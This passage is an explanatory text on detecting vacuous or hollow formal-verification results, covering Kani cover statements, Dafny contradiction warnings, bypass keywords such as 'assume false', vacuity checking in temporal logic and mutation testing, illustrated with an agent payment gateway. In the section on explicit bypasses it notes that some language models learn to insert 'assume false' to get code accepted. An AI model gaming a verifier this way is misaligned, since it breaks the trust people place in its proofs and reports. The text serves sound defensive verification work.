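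Kani, a model checker for Rust, has a statement for this purpose. An engineer writes a harness, a small program that generates arbitrary inputs and calls the code under test, and inserts `kani::cover!(condition)` at some line. Kani then searches for a run that reaches the line and meets the condition. Kani's *Cover statement*, the design document, explains that Kani translates this into two assertions:

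```
assert(false)         -- if this is proved, no run reaches the line
assert(!condition)    -- if this is proved, no run meets the condition
```

If both assertions fail, Kani reports SATISFIED. If it proves the first, it reports UNREACHABLE. If it proves only the second, it reports UNSATISFIABLE. Kani can also turn a run it finds into an ordinary unit test.

Kani (2023) works through a case in which cover statements expose a faulty harness. The function under test should generate arrays in which the last element of every slice is at least the sum of the slice's other elements. The harness picks an arbitrary slice like this:

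```
assume(end < length)
assume(start <= end)
slice = array[start..end]      -- leaves out the element at position end
```

Verification succeeds, but the statement `kani::cover!(slice.len() == arr.len())` is UNSATISFIABLE because no slice includes the array's last element. The harness would therefore accept the faulty array [5, 8, 20, 57, 70], even though 20 + 57 is more than 70. Changing the first assumption to `end <= length` in the original version lets slices include the last element and still allows empty slices, and the faulty array then fails verification. Including the element at position `end` instead would prevent the harness from producing an empty slice, as a second cover statement shows.

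The assumptions in this harness never contradict each other, so a smoke test would have passed. Cover statements can catch this milder fault, but only if the engineer thinks to write one for the missing case.

Unsatisfied cover statements don't make Kani's verification fail by default because, according to the design document, a statement inside a shared function may be irrelevant to some of the harnesses. The document also describes an option, `--fail-uncoverable`, to change this. Kani also automatically labels some ordinary assertions UNREACHABLE. Kani's *Verification results* shows a summary with 41 unreachable checks and 0 of 1 cover properties satisfied, followed by "VERIFICATION:- SUCCESSFUL". Few people will read such details in a large project. *Kani*, a paper about the tool, reports that the campaign to verify Rust's standard library runs over 16,000 harnesses on every code change.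 A project of that size would benefit from a build that fails when an important cover statement is unsatisfied.

### Asking which assumptions a proof used

When a solver finds that a set of statements is unsatisfiable, it can often return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset that is unsatisfiable on its own. For claim D, lines 1 and 2 form a core. The core doesn't include the negated assertion, so the proof doesn't depend on the goal.

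Dafny's option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` checks for proofs that rely on contradictory assumptions. On Tomb and Joshi's search function, it prints "proved using contradictory assumptions: assertion always holds". A companion option, `--warn-redundant-assumptions`, lists assumptions that no proof needed. Dafny (2023) gives the example of a binary search that requires a sorted array but is only proved to stay within the array's bounds. That proof doesn't need the array to be sorted, which suggests that the author forgot to specify the search result.

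Mei and Douglas do something similar in Lean. They replace a theorem's conclusion with an opaque placeholder and check whether the old proof still compiles. If it does, the proof didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory.

These methods examine only one proof. If the solver finds a proof that doesn't use the contradiction, they give no warning, though a smoke test might still find the contradiction. Cores also need not be minimal, so a solver may include the goal unnecessarily and hide the problem.

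| Tool | How to run the check | Sign of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Frama-C/WP | `-wp-smoke-tests` | "Failed" smoke test |
| Certora | `--rule_sanity basic` | Yellow icon on `rule_not_vacuous` |
| Dafny | `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` | "proved using contradictory assumptions" |
| Kani | `kani::cover!(condition)` in the code | UNSATISFIABLE or UNREACHABLE |

### Explicit bypasses

A bypass is a construct that makes the verifier accept something without proof. The bluntest is `assume false`, which makes everything after it provable. Engineers use it to postpone a difficult proof, and some language models learn to use it to get their code accepted. Unlike a contradiction between two preconditions, a bypass usually has a recognisable keyword, so a text search will find it:

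```
Dafny   assume   {:axiom}   {:extern}   {:verify false}
Verus   assume   external_body   external_fn_specification   verifier::external
Lean    sorry    axiom
```

Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* explains the entries for Verus, a verifier for Rust. For example, `external_body` on a proof function turns its statement into an axiom, and on an executable function it makes the verifier assume the contract holds without checking the code.

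A search finds the bypasses but doesn't show whether the assumed statements are true. OpenJML's *Assume Statements*, part of the documentation for a Java verifier, recommends replacing each `assume` with an `assert` to see whether the verifier can prove it. Any assumption it can't prove needs an independent argument. This replacement also catches proofs that assume what they should test. In one of OpenJML's examples, a loop searches an array for a zero. The code assumes at every step that the index is within the array, and afterwards asserts the same thing. If the array contains no zero, the real program reads past the end. A smoke test would not detect this problem, because the assumption holds for arrays that contain a zero and is therefore consistent.

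### What the checks miss

A precondition can be consistent and still rule out most of the inputs that matter. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-written contract for a function that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters alone. The precondition admits only characters from 'A' to 'z', which excludes '+' and '~'. A smoke test still passes because 'B' is a valid input, so one successful example is weak evidence of how much of the input range a proof covers.

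The result also depends on where the reviewer places the test. The contract of Tomb and Joshi's search function is consistent for positions 0 and 5, so a test of the contract alone would pass. The contradiction appears only after a call with adjacent positions.

Time limits can also cause smoke tests to miss problems. Blanchard and colleagues report on a JavaCard virtual machine, the software that runs programs on smart cards, with over 7,000 lines of C. With a limit of two seconds per smoke test, the solver proved `false` in six places that simpler analyses had not already identified. With one second, it found only one of the six. Raising the limit to three, five or ten seconds revealed no more, which suggests that two seconds was enough for this project, though it may not be for others.

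### False alarms and measured rates

Some code is supposed to be unreachable. A function may check for division by zero even though its precondition rules that out, and code after a call to `exit` should never run. Proofs by contradiction also derive "false" on purpose. In Frama-C, an engineer can mark an intentionally dead branch with `assert \false`, and in Dafny the attribute `{:contradiction}` silences the warning. Frama-C still has to prove the assertion, so `assert \false` is safer than `assume false`. But the proof will also succeed if the branch is dead because of a mistaken assumption, so a reviewer should ask for the reason behind each mark.

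On the JavaCard project, 37 of 2,350 smoke tests (1.6%) failed, and all 37 were false alarms about code that the team had deliberately excluded through its assumptions. But the team had used smoke tests throughout development, so it had probably already fixed the real contradictions. The tests added about 20 minutes (8%) to the total proof time.

Tomb and Joshi's four code bases contained nearly 23,000 proof goals and produced 168 warnings about contradictory assumptions:

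| Cause | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent background axioms in Dafny | 69 |
| Proof or specification code for impossible cases | 40 |
| Intentional proofs by contradiction | 31 |
| Direct use of `assume false` | 17 |
| Runtime tests of facts already proved | 9 |
| Dead code | 2 |

All 69 warnings in the first row came from one project and from the single inconsistency in Dafny's axioms. Most of the others pointed to code that someone could tidy up, and a text search would also have found the 17 uses of `assume false`. The older smoke-testing feature in Boogie, the language into which Dafny translates programs, was much noisier. On the one project where Tomb and Joshi could compare the two, it gave 2,897 warnings, against 78 of all kinds from the new method. However, tracking the assumptions, as the new method does, can make difficult proofs fail. On that same project, failures rose from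 3 to 15 out of 11,042 goals.

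## Vacuity checking in model checking

Claim C passes a smoke test because its assumptions are consistent. However, large payments never occur in the model, so the approval requirement never applies. Model-checking researchers look for such faults systematically by changing one part of a property at a time and checking whether the model still satisfies it.

### Reading temporal formulas

A model checker represents the system as a graph. Each state lists the basic propositions that are true in it, such as "large" (the current action is a large payment) or "approved" (the approval bit is 1), and arrows lead to the possible next states. A trace is an endless walk along the arrows. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes traces with a few operators:

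```
G p      p holds now and at every later step      ("always", also written □p)
F p      p holds now or at some later step        ("eventually", also written ◇p)
X p      p holds at the next step
p U q    q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that
```

"Always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a grant" becomes

G (request → F grant)

The arrow is ordinary logical implication, so the bracketed part is true at any step without a request. A model satisfies an LTL formula if all of its traces do.

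Computation tree logic (CTL) can describe choices between futures. In CTL, each temporal operator comes directly after an A, for "on every path from here", or an E, for "on some path from here". The requirement that every request is eventually followed by a grant is written AG (request → AF grant). A larger logic, CTL\*, contains both CTL and linear temporal logic (LTL).

### From antecedent failure to vacuity

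In a 1994 paper on verifying a microprocessor, Beatty and Bryant described antecedent failure, in which a property of the form AG (p → q) holds only because its antecedent, p, is false in every reachable state. Engineers guarded against this by writing extra formulas to check that p could occur. In *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (2003), Armoni, Fix and colleagues called this approach "rather unsystematic" and said that, as far as they knew, it still prevailed in industry.

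Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, automated the search in 1997 and extended it to other parts of a formula. Their paper is the source of the 20% figure for first verification runs on new hardware designs, which they called typical. They also wrote that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. Later papers, including Gurfinkel and Chechik's *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), repeat the figure as evidence that vacuity is a serious problem. The figure appears to be a rule of thumb from several years of practice, and it applies to first runs, when we would expect the most mistakes.

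In their formal definition, a formula φ passes vacuously in a model K if K satisfies φ and φ has a subformula ψ such that

K ⊨ φ[ψ ← x] for every formula x

Here ⊨ means "satisfies", and φ[ψ ← x] is φ with x in place of ψ.

According to *Timed Vacuity*, most industrial model checkers include some form of vacuity detection. The paper extends the idea to real-time systems and checks whether the time limits in a property affect the verification result.

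### The replacement algorithm

There are infinitely many formulas x, so it is impossible to try them all, but if ψ occurs only once, a single replacement is usually enough. In G (large → approved), the formula is harder to satisfy the fewer steps at which "approved" is true, so replacing "approved" with "false" gives the strictest test. If the model satisfies the formula with "false", it satisfies it with any other replacement. For "large", the strictest replacement is "true", because the requirement then applies at every step.

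The general procedure is as follows.

1. Check that the model satisfies φ.
2. Choose one occurrence of a subformula ψ and count the negations that apply to it. The left side of an implication counts as a negation, because p → q means "not p, or q". An even count gives ψ positive polarity, and an odd count gives it negative polarity.
3. Replace ψ with "false" if its polarity is positive and with "true" if it is negative.
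4. Run the model checker on the new, stronger formula.
5. If the stronger formula passes, ψ plays no role and φ passes vacuously. If it fails, read the counterexample as a witness. This trace satisfies φ, but only because of ψ.

(Many papers call the stronger formula a "witness formula", whether or not it produces a witness.)

The payment property gives two stronger formulas:

```
G (large → false)      is the same as   G ¬large      "there is never a large payment"
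G (true → approved)    is the same as   G approved    "an approval is always on record"
```

The results for three of the vendor's claims are below. They assume that, in the models for claims C and E, the agent can read data before anyone approves anything.

| Formula | Claim C | Claim D | Claim E |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (large → approved) | passes | passes | passes |
| G ¬large | passes | passes | fails |
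| G approved | fails | passes | fails |

For claim E, the counterexample to "there is never a large payment" is a trace that contains a large payment. Since the model satisfies the original property, an approval must be on record at that step. A reviewer wants to see this witness, which takes a minute to read.

For claim C, "there is never a large payment" passes. The reviewer's next step depends on why. If the $500 spending cap comes from a test configuration, the model is wrong and the engineers need to repeat the proof without the cap. If the deployed gateway really has the cap, the vendor has proved something stronger than it claimed, and should say so.

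Claim D passes everything because its assumptions contradict each other, which a smoke test would already have shown.

None of the three claims passes only the last formula, but a claim could. Suppose the model sets the approval bit to 1 at the start and never clears it. Large payments occur, and each has an approval on record, so the usual check for a trigger finds nothing wrong. But "an approval is always on record" also passes, which means the model never runs the gateway without an approval, and a gateway that ignored the bit would also satisfy the property.

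Even when both stronger formulas fail, as they do for claim E, the gateway may never have refused a payment. For example, the agent in a model might request large payments only after getting approval. If the model contains approved large payments and also reads without approval, both formulas fail as they should. But the claim would hold even without the gateway's approval test, because the agent never requests a large payment without approval. Vacuity checking can't detect this because it changes only the property, not the system.

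### Which parts to replace

In G (request → F grant), replacing either "grant" or "F grant" with "false" gives "there is never a request". In general, if a subformula doesn't affect whether the formula holds, neither does anything inside it. Replacing individual propositions is therefore enough to tell whether a formula is vacuous.

A vacuous pass is easier to understand when the replaced part of the formula is larger. Armoni and colleagues describe a property of an Intel design that passed vacuously because a wrong assumption about the environment held one signal at "false". Replacing a whole named expression gave a stronger formula that made the problem easy to see, while replacing a single signal deep inside the property gave one that was much harder to read. By their count, testing parts of every size takes at most about twice as many runs as testing only the individual propositions.

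They also give a syntactic shortcut. If "a and b" occurs with positive polarity and matters to the result, then a and b must each matter, because replacing either with "false" makes the conjunction false. The tool can therefore skip checking a and b themselves, but it must still check the parts inside them.

### Competing definitions

Beer and colleagues' method applied to a restricted part of CTL and replaced only one subformula per property. It was fast because it needed only one extra run, on a formula that was often trivial. In 1999, Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to all of CTL\* and to every occurrence of every subformula, which requires one extra run per occurrence.

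Both methods can miss vacuity when a proposition appears more than once. For example, G (p → p) is a tautology, so p should be irrelevant. Replacing the first p with "true" gives G p, and replacing the second with "false" gives G ¬p. Both fail in a model where p is sometimes true and sometimes false, so the algorithm reports that the tautology passes non-vacuously.

An obvious fix is to replace all the occurrences together, first with "true" and then with "false". This catches G (p → p), but it raises false alarms elsewhere. Consider

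AG (AX approved ∨ AX ¬approved)

This property requires the current state to determine the next value of the approval bit, so the bit must be 1 in all possible next states or 0 in all of them. A model in which the bit changes at random violates the property. But if "true" or "false" replaces "approved", one of the two halves always holds, so this fix would label every pass vacuous.

Armoni and colleagues instead replace all occurrences of a subformula with a new variable that can take any value at any step. If the property still holds for every choice of values, it is vacuous in that subformula. This notion, called trace vacuity, resembles havocking one part of the property. Checking it in LTL takes fairly little extra computation, because the model checker only needs to add one free Boolean variable to the model and run again. The running time stays linear in model size and exponential in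 formula length.

Their paper also considers two alternatives and rejects both. One lets the new variable depend only on the current state, so it has the same value whenever the system returns to that state. Deciding vacuity is then co-NP-complete in the size of the model, which they consider completely impractical. The other keeps Beer and colleagues' wording and allows any formula as a replacement, but they know of no algorithm for this in the general case.

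Under the second alternative, irrelevant details of the model can also change the verdict. Suppose a model has a single state, with an approval on record, and stays there forever. It satisfies "if an approval is on record now, one is on record at the next step". Every formula about this model has the same value at every step, so the property stays true whatever formula replaces "approved", and it counts as vacuous. Now add a proposition for whether the office lights are on, and suppose they go off after the first step. Replacing "approved" with "the lights are on" makes the property false, so it no longer counts as vacuous. Trace vacuity gives the verdict "not vacuous" with or without the lights.

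Gurfinkel and Chechik found that trace vacuity has a similar weakness in CTL and CTL\*. In the single-state model, each step has only one possible successor, so the next value of any variable is determined, and "approved" seems irrelevant to the earlier property about the approval bit's next value. But the model can also be drawn with two identical states, either of which may come next. Both versions satisfy the same CTL\* formulas, yet in the second the new variable can differ between the states and violate the property.

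Their solution, bisimulation vacuity, treats a part of a formula as irrelevant only if it is irrelevant in every model bisimilar to the original. (Two models are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other.) The property about the next value is not vacuous in "approved" for either drawing, which seems right, since its truth always depends on the actual values of the bit.

The table compares the four approaches on this property, using the model with a single state.

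| Approach | What it replaces | Verdict | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer and colleagues | One chosen subformula | Doesn't apply, because both halves contain a temporal operator | One extra run |
| Kupferman and Vardi | Each occurrence separately | Vacuous, because "AX ¬approved" plays no role | One extra run per occurrence |
| Trace vacuity | All occurrences together | Vacuous in "approved" | In LTL, one extra run per subformula, with one more variable |
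| Bisimulation vacuity | All occurrences together, in every bisimilar model | Not vacuous in "approved" | In general, exponential time for CTL and doubly exponential time for CTL\* |

The computational complexity in the last row is less of an obstacle than it looks, because Gurfinkel and Chechik show that ordinary model checking can detect vacuous passes for properties that use the path quantifier A but never E. These properties include all of LTL, where their definition agrees with trace vacuity.

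For a part that occurs only once, all of these definitions agree wherever they apply, so a reviewer of G (large → approved) does not need to choose among them. When a part is repeated, it is worth checking each occurrence separately and all of them together, as Armoni and colleagues recommend. Their example has the form p ∧ G (q → p), in a model where q never holds. The second p has no effect on whether the formula holds, but a check that replaces both occurrences together misses this because the first p does have an effect.

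Their measurements on seven properties of Intel processor designs show how much the time needed for vacuity checking varies. For one property, checking the original formula took 1,936 seconds and checking five stronger formulas took 2,051 seconds. For another, the original took 611 seconds and four stronger formulas took 16,132 seconds. A bounded model checker, which searches for counterexamples up to a limited length, refuted those four in 25 seconds. Bounded model checking suits this task because one hopes that the stronger formulas will fail. But on four of the seven properties it was still running after eight hours, and at least three of those had stronger formulas that were true and so had no counterexamples.

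### What a thorough check finds

Purandare and Somenzi (2002), in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, tested whether replacing every proposition is worthwhile. They checked 588 formulas on 88 models and compared the results with those from Beer and colleagues' method.

| | One replacement per formula | Every proposition |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas the method can handle | 411 | 588 |
| Formulas that passed vacuously | 34 | 100 |
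| Models with a vacuous pass | 8 | 35 |

Of the 588 formulas, 470 passed, and about 21% of those passes were vacuous under the thorough check. This is close to IBM's 20%, but that may be a coincidence, since the models included a tic-tac-toe game and other examples that were not new hardware designs. The thorough check generated 2,880 stronger formulas, of which 547 (19%) passed.

Checking for vacuity usually added little time, because the algorithm checks the original formula and all its stronger replacements in one pass. Any state that satisfies a stronger formula also satisfies the original, so the algorithm can use the solution to one problem as a starting point for the other. Checking the stronger formulas one after another took considerably longer.

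Their best example is a floating-point multiplier. One of its properties requires that if an operation starts with two valid inputs, the output is valid. ("Valid" here excludes certain very small numbers that the circuit doesn't support.) Beer and colleagues' method reported no problems with the multiplier's properties. It replaces only the right-hand side of such an implication, which gives "the trigger never occurs", and the trigger does occur in the first clock cycle. The thorough check made 24 replacements in this one property, and 20 of them passed. Investigating them led to two errors:

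- The model of the environment never assigned a value to one of the multiplier's inputs, the start signal.
- The top bit of the exponent could be wrong because of an overflow.

It also turned out that the output is always valid, whatever the inputs. The property could therefore drop its trigger altogether and become stronger.

In another model, a circuit that averages the minimum and maximum of a stream of numbers, the check found no errors but suggested a stronger property that the circuit satisfies.

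Other vacuous passes were false alarms. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise about sharing resources, philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. One property forbids two neighbours from holding the same chopstick. It describes a philosopher with the right chopstick as being in the state "right" or the state "both". If the model stores these states as two bits, one per chopstick, the left chopstick's bit doesn't affect whether this description holds, so the check reports a vacuous pass. The shorter property it suggests is equivalent to the original, so there is no benefit in changing it.

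Purandare and Somenzi considered this a reasonable tradeoff and wrote that most vacuous passes led to better verification. But their totals count vacuous passes, not confirmed errors, so they don't show how often a user would have agreed.

### Vacuity in every system

Some formulas are vacuous regardless of the model. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, define a formula as inherently vacuous if it has a part ψ that one can replace in the most demanding way and still have an equivalent formula. One of their examples is

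G (busy → F grant) ∧ G (¬busy → F grant)

The system is always either busy or not busy, so the proposition "busy" has no effect and the formula is equivalent to G F grant, which means that grants keep occurring forever. Two engineers who each specify one mode of operation could easily produce this formula together, though nobody would write it deliberately.

A definition that seems broader calls a formula inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously, even if the irrelevant part differs between systems. Fisman and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent. Suppose each part of the formula matters in at least one system that satisfies the formula. These systems can be combined into one large system that can start in any of them. Each trace of the large system comes from a system that satisfies the formula, so the large system satisfies it too. Every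 part of the formula matters somewhere in the large system, so the large system doesn't satisfy the formula vacuously. Therefore, if every system that satisfies a formula does so vacuously, there must be a single part that is irrelevant in all of them.

To test a part ψ, one asks a solver whether any trace satisfies

φ ∧ ¬φ[ψ ← x]

where x is a new proposition. If no such trace exists, φ is inherently vacuous. In complexity terms this is no harder than checking whether an LTL formula is satisfiable at all. It also doesn't need a model, so an author can run it before anyone has designed the system.

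Tautologies are the extreme case. A beginner who wants to require that an error signal stays on forever once it is on might write

G (error → (error U error))

But "error U error" is true whenever the error signal is on, so the formula holds in every system. The removal test also catches this mistake. The correct formula would be G (error → G error).

Inherent vacuity can reveal mistakes that the removal test misses. Suppose an engineer wants to require that if no grant follows one cycle after a request, none follows two cycles after it either. Fisman and colleagues describe this faulty attempt:

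G ¬(request → X (¬grant → X grant))

The outer negation is in the wrong place. As written, the formula requires a request at every step and rules out grants after the first step. It is not a tautology, so it passes the removal test. But replacing the second "grant" with "false" leaves an equivalent formula, which should prompt the author to recheck the original. This replacement normally weakens a formula, so it is useful to test replacements that weaken it as well as those that strengthen it.

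Whole properties can also be redundant. Fisman and colleagues cite earlier work on a real hardware block with 50 formulas. In one set of 17 formulas, nine were redundant, meaning that the others in the set already implied them. So a vendor who advertises 17 verified properties may have far fewer independent ones. Engineers can have good reasons to keep a redundant formula, for example if they plan to refine the requirements for each mode separately. Redundancy does not harm a safety claim as long as nobody counts the same guarantee twice.

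### Which vacuous passes matter

Later experience contradicted IBM's claim that vacuous passes always point to a real problem. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) note that studies report vacuities which the people verifying the system don't consider a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also require slow algorithms, so users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them. Shoham Ben-David, the lead author, had also co-written IBM's 1997 paper.

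In *A framework for ranking vacuity results*, Ben-David and Kupferman (2013) propose ranking vacuity results by probability. They report that users regard some results as "interesting to know" at most. They warn that without a ranking, designers often ignore vacuity information altogether and so may miss real problems.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the methods changed in between. The 1997 method made one drastic replacement per formula, and a formula that still passes after it usually has a serious problem. Later methods test every part of a formula, so they also report redundant parts like those in the dining philosophers example. On Purandare and Somenzi's models, the thorough check flagged about three times as many formulas as the original method.

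Ben-David and colleagues propose a narrower check for what they call temporal antecedent failure. Ordinary antecedent failure concerns a trigger that is true or false at a single step, but in hardware specification languages such as PSL, a trigger can also be a sequence of events. For the gateway, such a property might be "if a large payment times out and the gateway then retries it, an approval is on record at the retry". Roughly speaking, the property has temporal antecedent failure if no trace of the model completes the sequence. If large payments and timeouts occur in the model but retries never follow, the approval requirement never applies.

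To verify a property, the model checker builds an automaton, a small machine that reads a trace and tracks how much of the pattern has appeared. Ben-David and colleagues use this same automaton to detect this type of vacuity and explain its cause, and they measured a negligible increase in total running time. In their experience, this type of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property.

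IBM's original claim also rested on experience, so the word "always" calls for some caution. Still, it is hard to think of a harmless reason why a safety property's trigger would never occur. The most likely one is that the engineers deliberately excluded the trigger from this model and covered it in another, and a reviewer can ask to see that other proof. Armoni and colleagues similarly found at Intel that vacuity checks were most effective when simplifications and assumptions had removed an important part of the model, as happened in claim C.

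However, the narrower search for antecedent failure would have missed both the unassigned input and the overflow in the multiplier, because the property's trigger did occur. It would also miss a gateway model whose approval bit is stuck at 1. When a safety claim depends heavily on a property, it therefore seems worth making all the replacements and asking for an explanation of each one that passes. G (large → approved) has only two propositions to replace, so this would take two extra runs.

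## Changing the system to see whether the proof fails

Vacuity checking changes only the property, so it can't show whether claim E, that every large payment has an approval on record, depends on the gateway's approval test. A reviewer can find out by deleting the test from the model and running the proof again.

The edited copy is called a mutant. If the proof now fails, the property is said to kill the mutant; if the proof still succeeds, the mutant survives. In the claim M ∩ H ⊆ P, the reviewer replaces the model M with a faulty M′ and hopes that the inclusion no longer holds. Software engineers have long judged test suites the same way, by planting faults and counting how many the tests catch. Ball and Kupferman describe changing the system as the complement of vacuity checking: if a changed system still satisfies the property, the property doesn't cover part of the system.

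### Five mutants of the gateway

Here is a simple gateway that satisfies claims A and E in a model where the agent may request any payment at any time. A manager's approval sets `approved` to 1, and line 6 clears it after a large payment. The risk score goes to a dashboard and doesn't affect the payment.

```
1  LIMIT = 1000
2  score = sigmoid(model(request))
3  if amount > LIMIT and approved == 0: refuse and stop
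4  log("Sent " + amount)
5  pay(amount)
6  if amount > LIMIT: approved = 0
```

| Mutant | Change | Claim E | Claim A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval check deleted | Remove line 3 | Kills | Misses |
| Limit raised to $10,000 | Edit line 1 | Kills | Misses |
| One approval reused for later payments | Remove line 6 | Misses | Misses |
| Log text changed | "Paid" instead of "Sent" in line 4 | Misses | Misses |
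| Sigmoid removed | `score = model(request)` in line 2 | Misses | Kills |

With the check deleted, the verifier finds a $1,200 payment with the bit at 0. With the limit raised, it finds an unapproved payment of $5,000. It catches this second mutation because claim E uses the literal condition `amount > 1000`. If the claim used `amount > LIMIT` instead, the mutation would change the claim along with the code, and the mutant would survive.

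Claim E still holds when an approval is reused, because it doesn't tie an approval to a particular payment. Claim A fails for the mutant without the sigmoid, because that mutant changes what the removal test held fixed.

The mutant that changes the log text is harmless, so it doesn't count. Claim E kills two of the four remaining mutants and claim A kills one, so their kill rates are 2/4 and 1/4.

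Only three of the mutants let money out without proper approval, and claim E kills two of them while claim A kills none, so the rates don't mean that claim A is half as good as claim E. The rates also depend heavily on which faults the reviewer thought of. Adding ten more mutants that push the score out of range would raise claim A to 11/14 and lower claim E to 2/14. Adding ten that break line 3 instead would raise claim E to 12/14, but the mutant that reuses an approval would still survive. That mutant is more useful than the rates because it shows that the author needs to require a separate approval for each large payment.

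Whether a change is harmless depends on who relies on the system. If the fraud team's software searches the log for the word "Sent", the new log text is a fault that neither claim rules out.

Claim C, whose model contains no large payments, kills none of the four mutants. As with claim D, a kill rate of zero is a reason to recheck the model and assumptions first.

### Coverage in model checking

Hoskote and colleagues brought this idea to model checking in 1999. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi explain in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* that the method flips the value of one signal in one state and checks the property again. If the property fails, it covers that state for that signal. The simplest algorithm runs the model checker once per state and returns the percentage of covered states and a list of the uncovered ones.

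Low coverage can mean that the specification is incomplete or that the system contains redundant parts. The result also depends on the algorithm. Hoskote and colleagues used a faster one that departs from the definition of coverage, and Chockler and colleagues point out that it reports some states as covered by a tautology. A tautology actually covers nothing, because no change to a system can make it fail.

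Chockler and colleagues also argue that mutations should leave the environment unchanged. The agent chooses the amount and the manager decides whether to approve, so flipping either doesn't produce a faulty gateway. The reviewer should mutate how the gateway responds to these inputs. They also suggest fixing a signal at 0 or 1 everywhere, instead of flipping it in one state. Fixing the gateway's "refuse" signal at 0 amounts to deleting line 3.

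Some mutants survive no matter what the property is. Suppose the reviewer disables the code that sends large payments. This only removes traces, so M′ ⊆ M, and if M ∩ H ⊆ P then M′ ∩ H ⊆ P. The same holds for any mutation that only removes behaviour, provided the property is one that every trace must satisfy.

Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi solve this in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* by running a vacuity check on the mutant. In the gateway without large payments, claim E still passes, but so does "there is never a large payment", which failed on the original gateway. Claim E therefore does apply to the disabled code. They call this vacuity coverage and the ordinary kind falsity coverage.

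Their example is the property that every grant to one user is eventually followed by a grant to another. Switching off the first user's grant leaves the property true, so falsity coverage would list that grant as irrelevant, even though the property is about that signal. Vacuity coverage correctly counts it as relevant. They also say that years of work on simulation coverage showed that no single measure is absolute, which is why engineers use several.

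### Mutating the specification or the code

"Mutation testing" can also mean changing the specification while leaving the code alone, which is closer to vacuity checking. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes one small change to a specification, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, and looks for a stronger version that the existing code and proof still satisfy. If there is one, the original specification allowed some behaviour that the code never produces, and a person has to decide whether that was intentional.

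One reason to mutate specifications rather than code is that specifications are shorter, so there are fewer mutants. Irrelevant mutants are also easier to discard automatically. If S is the original postcondition and S′ the mutated one, the tool tries to prove S ⇒ S′. If it succeeds, any code that satisfies S also satisfies S′, so rerunning the full proof would reveal nothing. For preconditions, the implication is reversed. The tool also discards mutants that make the specification vacuous. It then reruns the full proof with the remaining mutants and shows the user only the strongest ones that still verify.

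Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs in six real verified systems, with at least one in each. Mutation gave the first hint of only two. Five came from a quick check for inputs and outputs that the postconditions don't constrain, and three from small handwritten proofs about specific cases. One of the five was in an AWS encryption library, whose specification accepted an `Encrypt` function that returns a single zero byte for every input. One of the two bugs from mutation was in the file server daisy-nfsd, whose specification accepted an implementation that always returns an error.

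Across all their experiments, 61 mutants survived, and the researchers classed 13 of them as false positives. Eleven of these came from the model of the attacker in QBFT, a consensus protocol. A proof that holds against a strong attacker also holds against a weaker one, so mutants that restrict the attacker survive. These mutants were still useful, because when the researchers saw how little the attacker needed to do, they suspected that the original model was already too restrictive. Their handwritten proofs confirmed it.

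This method can miss a requirement that is absent. One of their test cases is a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order. With a correct sorting program, no mutant survived. They attribute this to extra loop invariants in the program's proof, but a single change to "each number is at most the next" would in any case be unlikely to produce the missing requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Mutating the code exposes the gap easily, because a program changed to return an empty list still meets the specification.

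Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) mutate the code in *MutDafny*. Their tool makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny programs, such as deleting a statement or replacing a variable with another of the same type. They derived ten of these from bug fixes in public Dafny projects, so that the mutants resemble real mistakes. The tool generated 118,458 mutants from 794 programs, and the specifications killed 82% on average.

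That 82% is an average over programs, so a program with ten mutants counts as much as one with a thousand. Pooling all the mutants that either verified or failed gives about 72%. The rate varies even more with the type of change. In the pooled count, the specifications killed 88% of the mutants with an inserted minus sign but only 36% of those with two neighbouring statements swapped, though many of the swaps probably don't change what the program does.

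Such a mutant is equivalent to the original, and no correct specification can kill it. To see how common this is, Amaral and colleagues inspected 284 survivors from 24 programs, which took one person eight hours:

| Reason for survival | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 |
| Weak specification | 77 |
| Unclear | 50 |

If this sample is typical, most survivors aren't faults, and the raw kill rate makes specifications look weaker than they are. But the 77 mutants in the second row led to five weak specifications, which is a lot for 24 short programs, though other researchers had already found three of them. One of the five was for a method that inserts a value into a search tree. The specification requires the result to be a valid search tree but doesn't require it to contain the new value, so a version that returns the tree unchanged also verifies.

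Three of the other weak specifications had nearly the same flaw. They cover functions that select elements from two arrays, and they require that every returned element belong in the result but not that the result be complete, so an empty list satisfies them. Yet these three had 12, 11 and 2 surviving mutants, so the number of survivors is a poor guide to how serious a weakness is.

### When the verifier gives up

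A proof can fail on a mutant because the mutant violates the property or because the verifier ran out of time. Amaral and colleagues leave timeouts out of the kill rate, and they had few of them (0.4% of mutants). FormalBench, a benchmark in which language models write specifications for Java programs, treats them as kills. Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, define its completeness rate as

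completeness rate = (mutants for which the verifier's answer is not "ok") / (all mutants)

They first run a tool that removes many equivalent mutants. They compared the rate with human judgment on 20 specifications. The 8 that people judged complete averaged 0.91, and the 12 judged incomplete averaged 0.77. The rate separates the two groups, but an incomplete specification can still score quite high.

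The completeness rate also covers only specifications that the original program satisfies. CodeLlama-34B scores 100%, but only 0.1% of its attempts verified, or about one program in 700.

Misu and colleagues, who developed Spec-Harness, examined the causes of these kills on 55 specifications. A postcondition rejected the mutant in only 27% of kills, while 32% were timeouts and 40% were other verification failures in the mutated code. The completeness rate still agreed fairly well with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect). The rate seems adequate for ranking specifications, but it doesn't measure the share of faults that a specification excludes.

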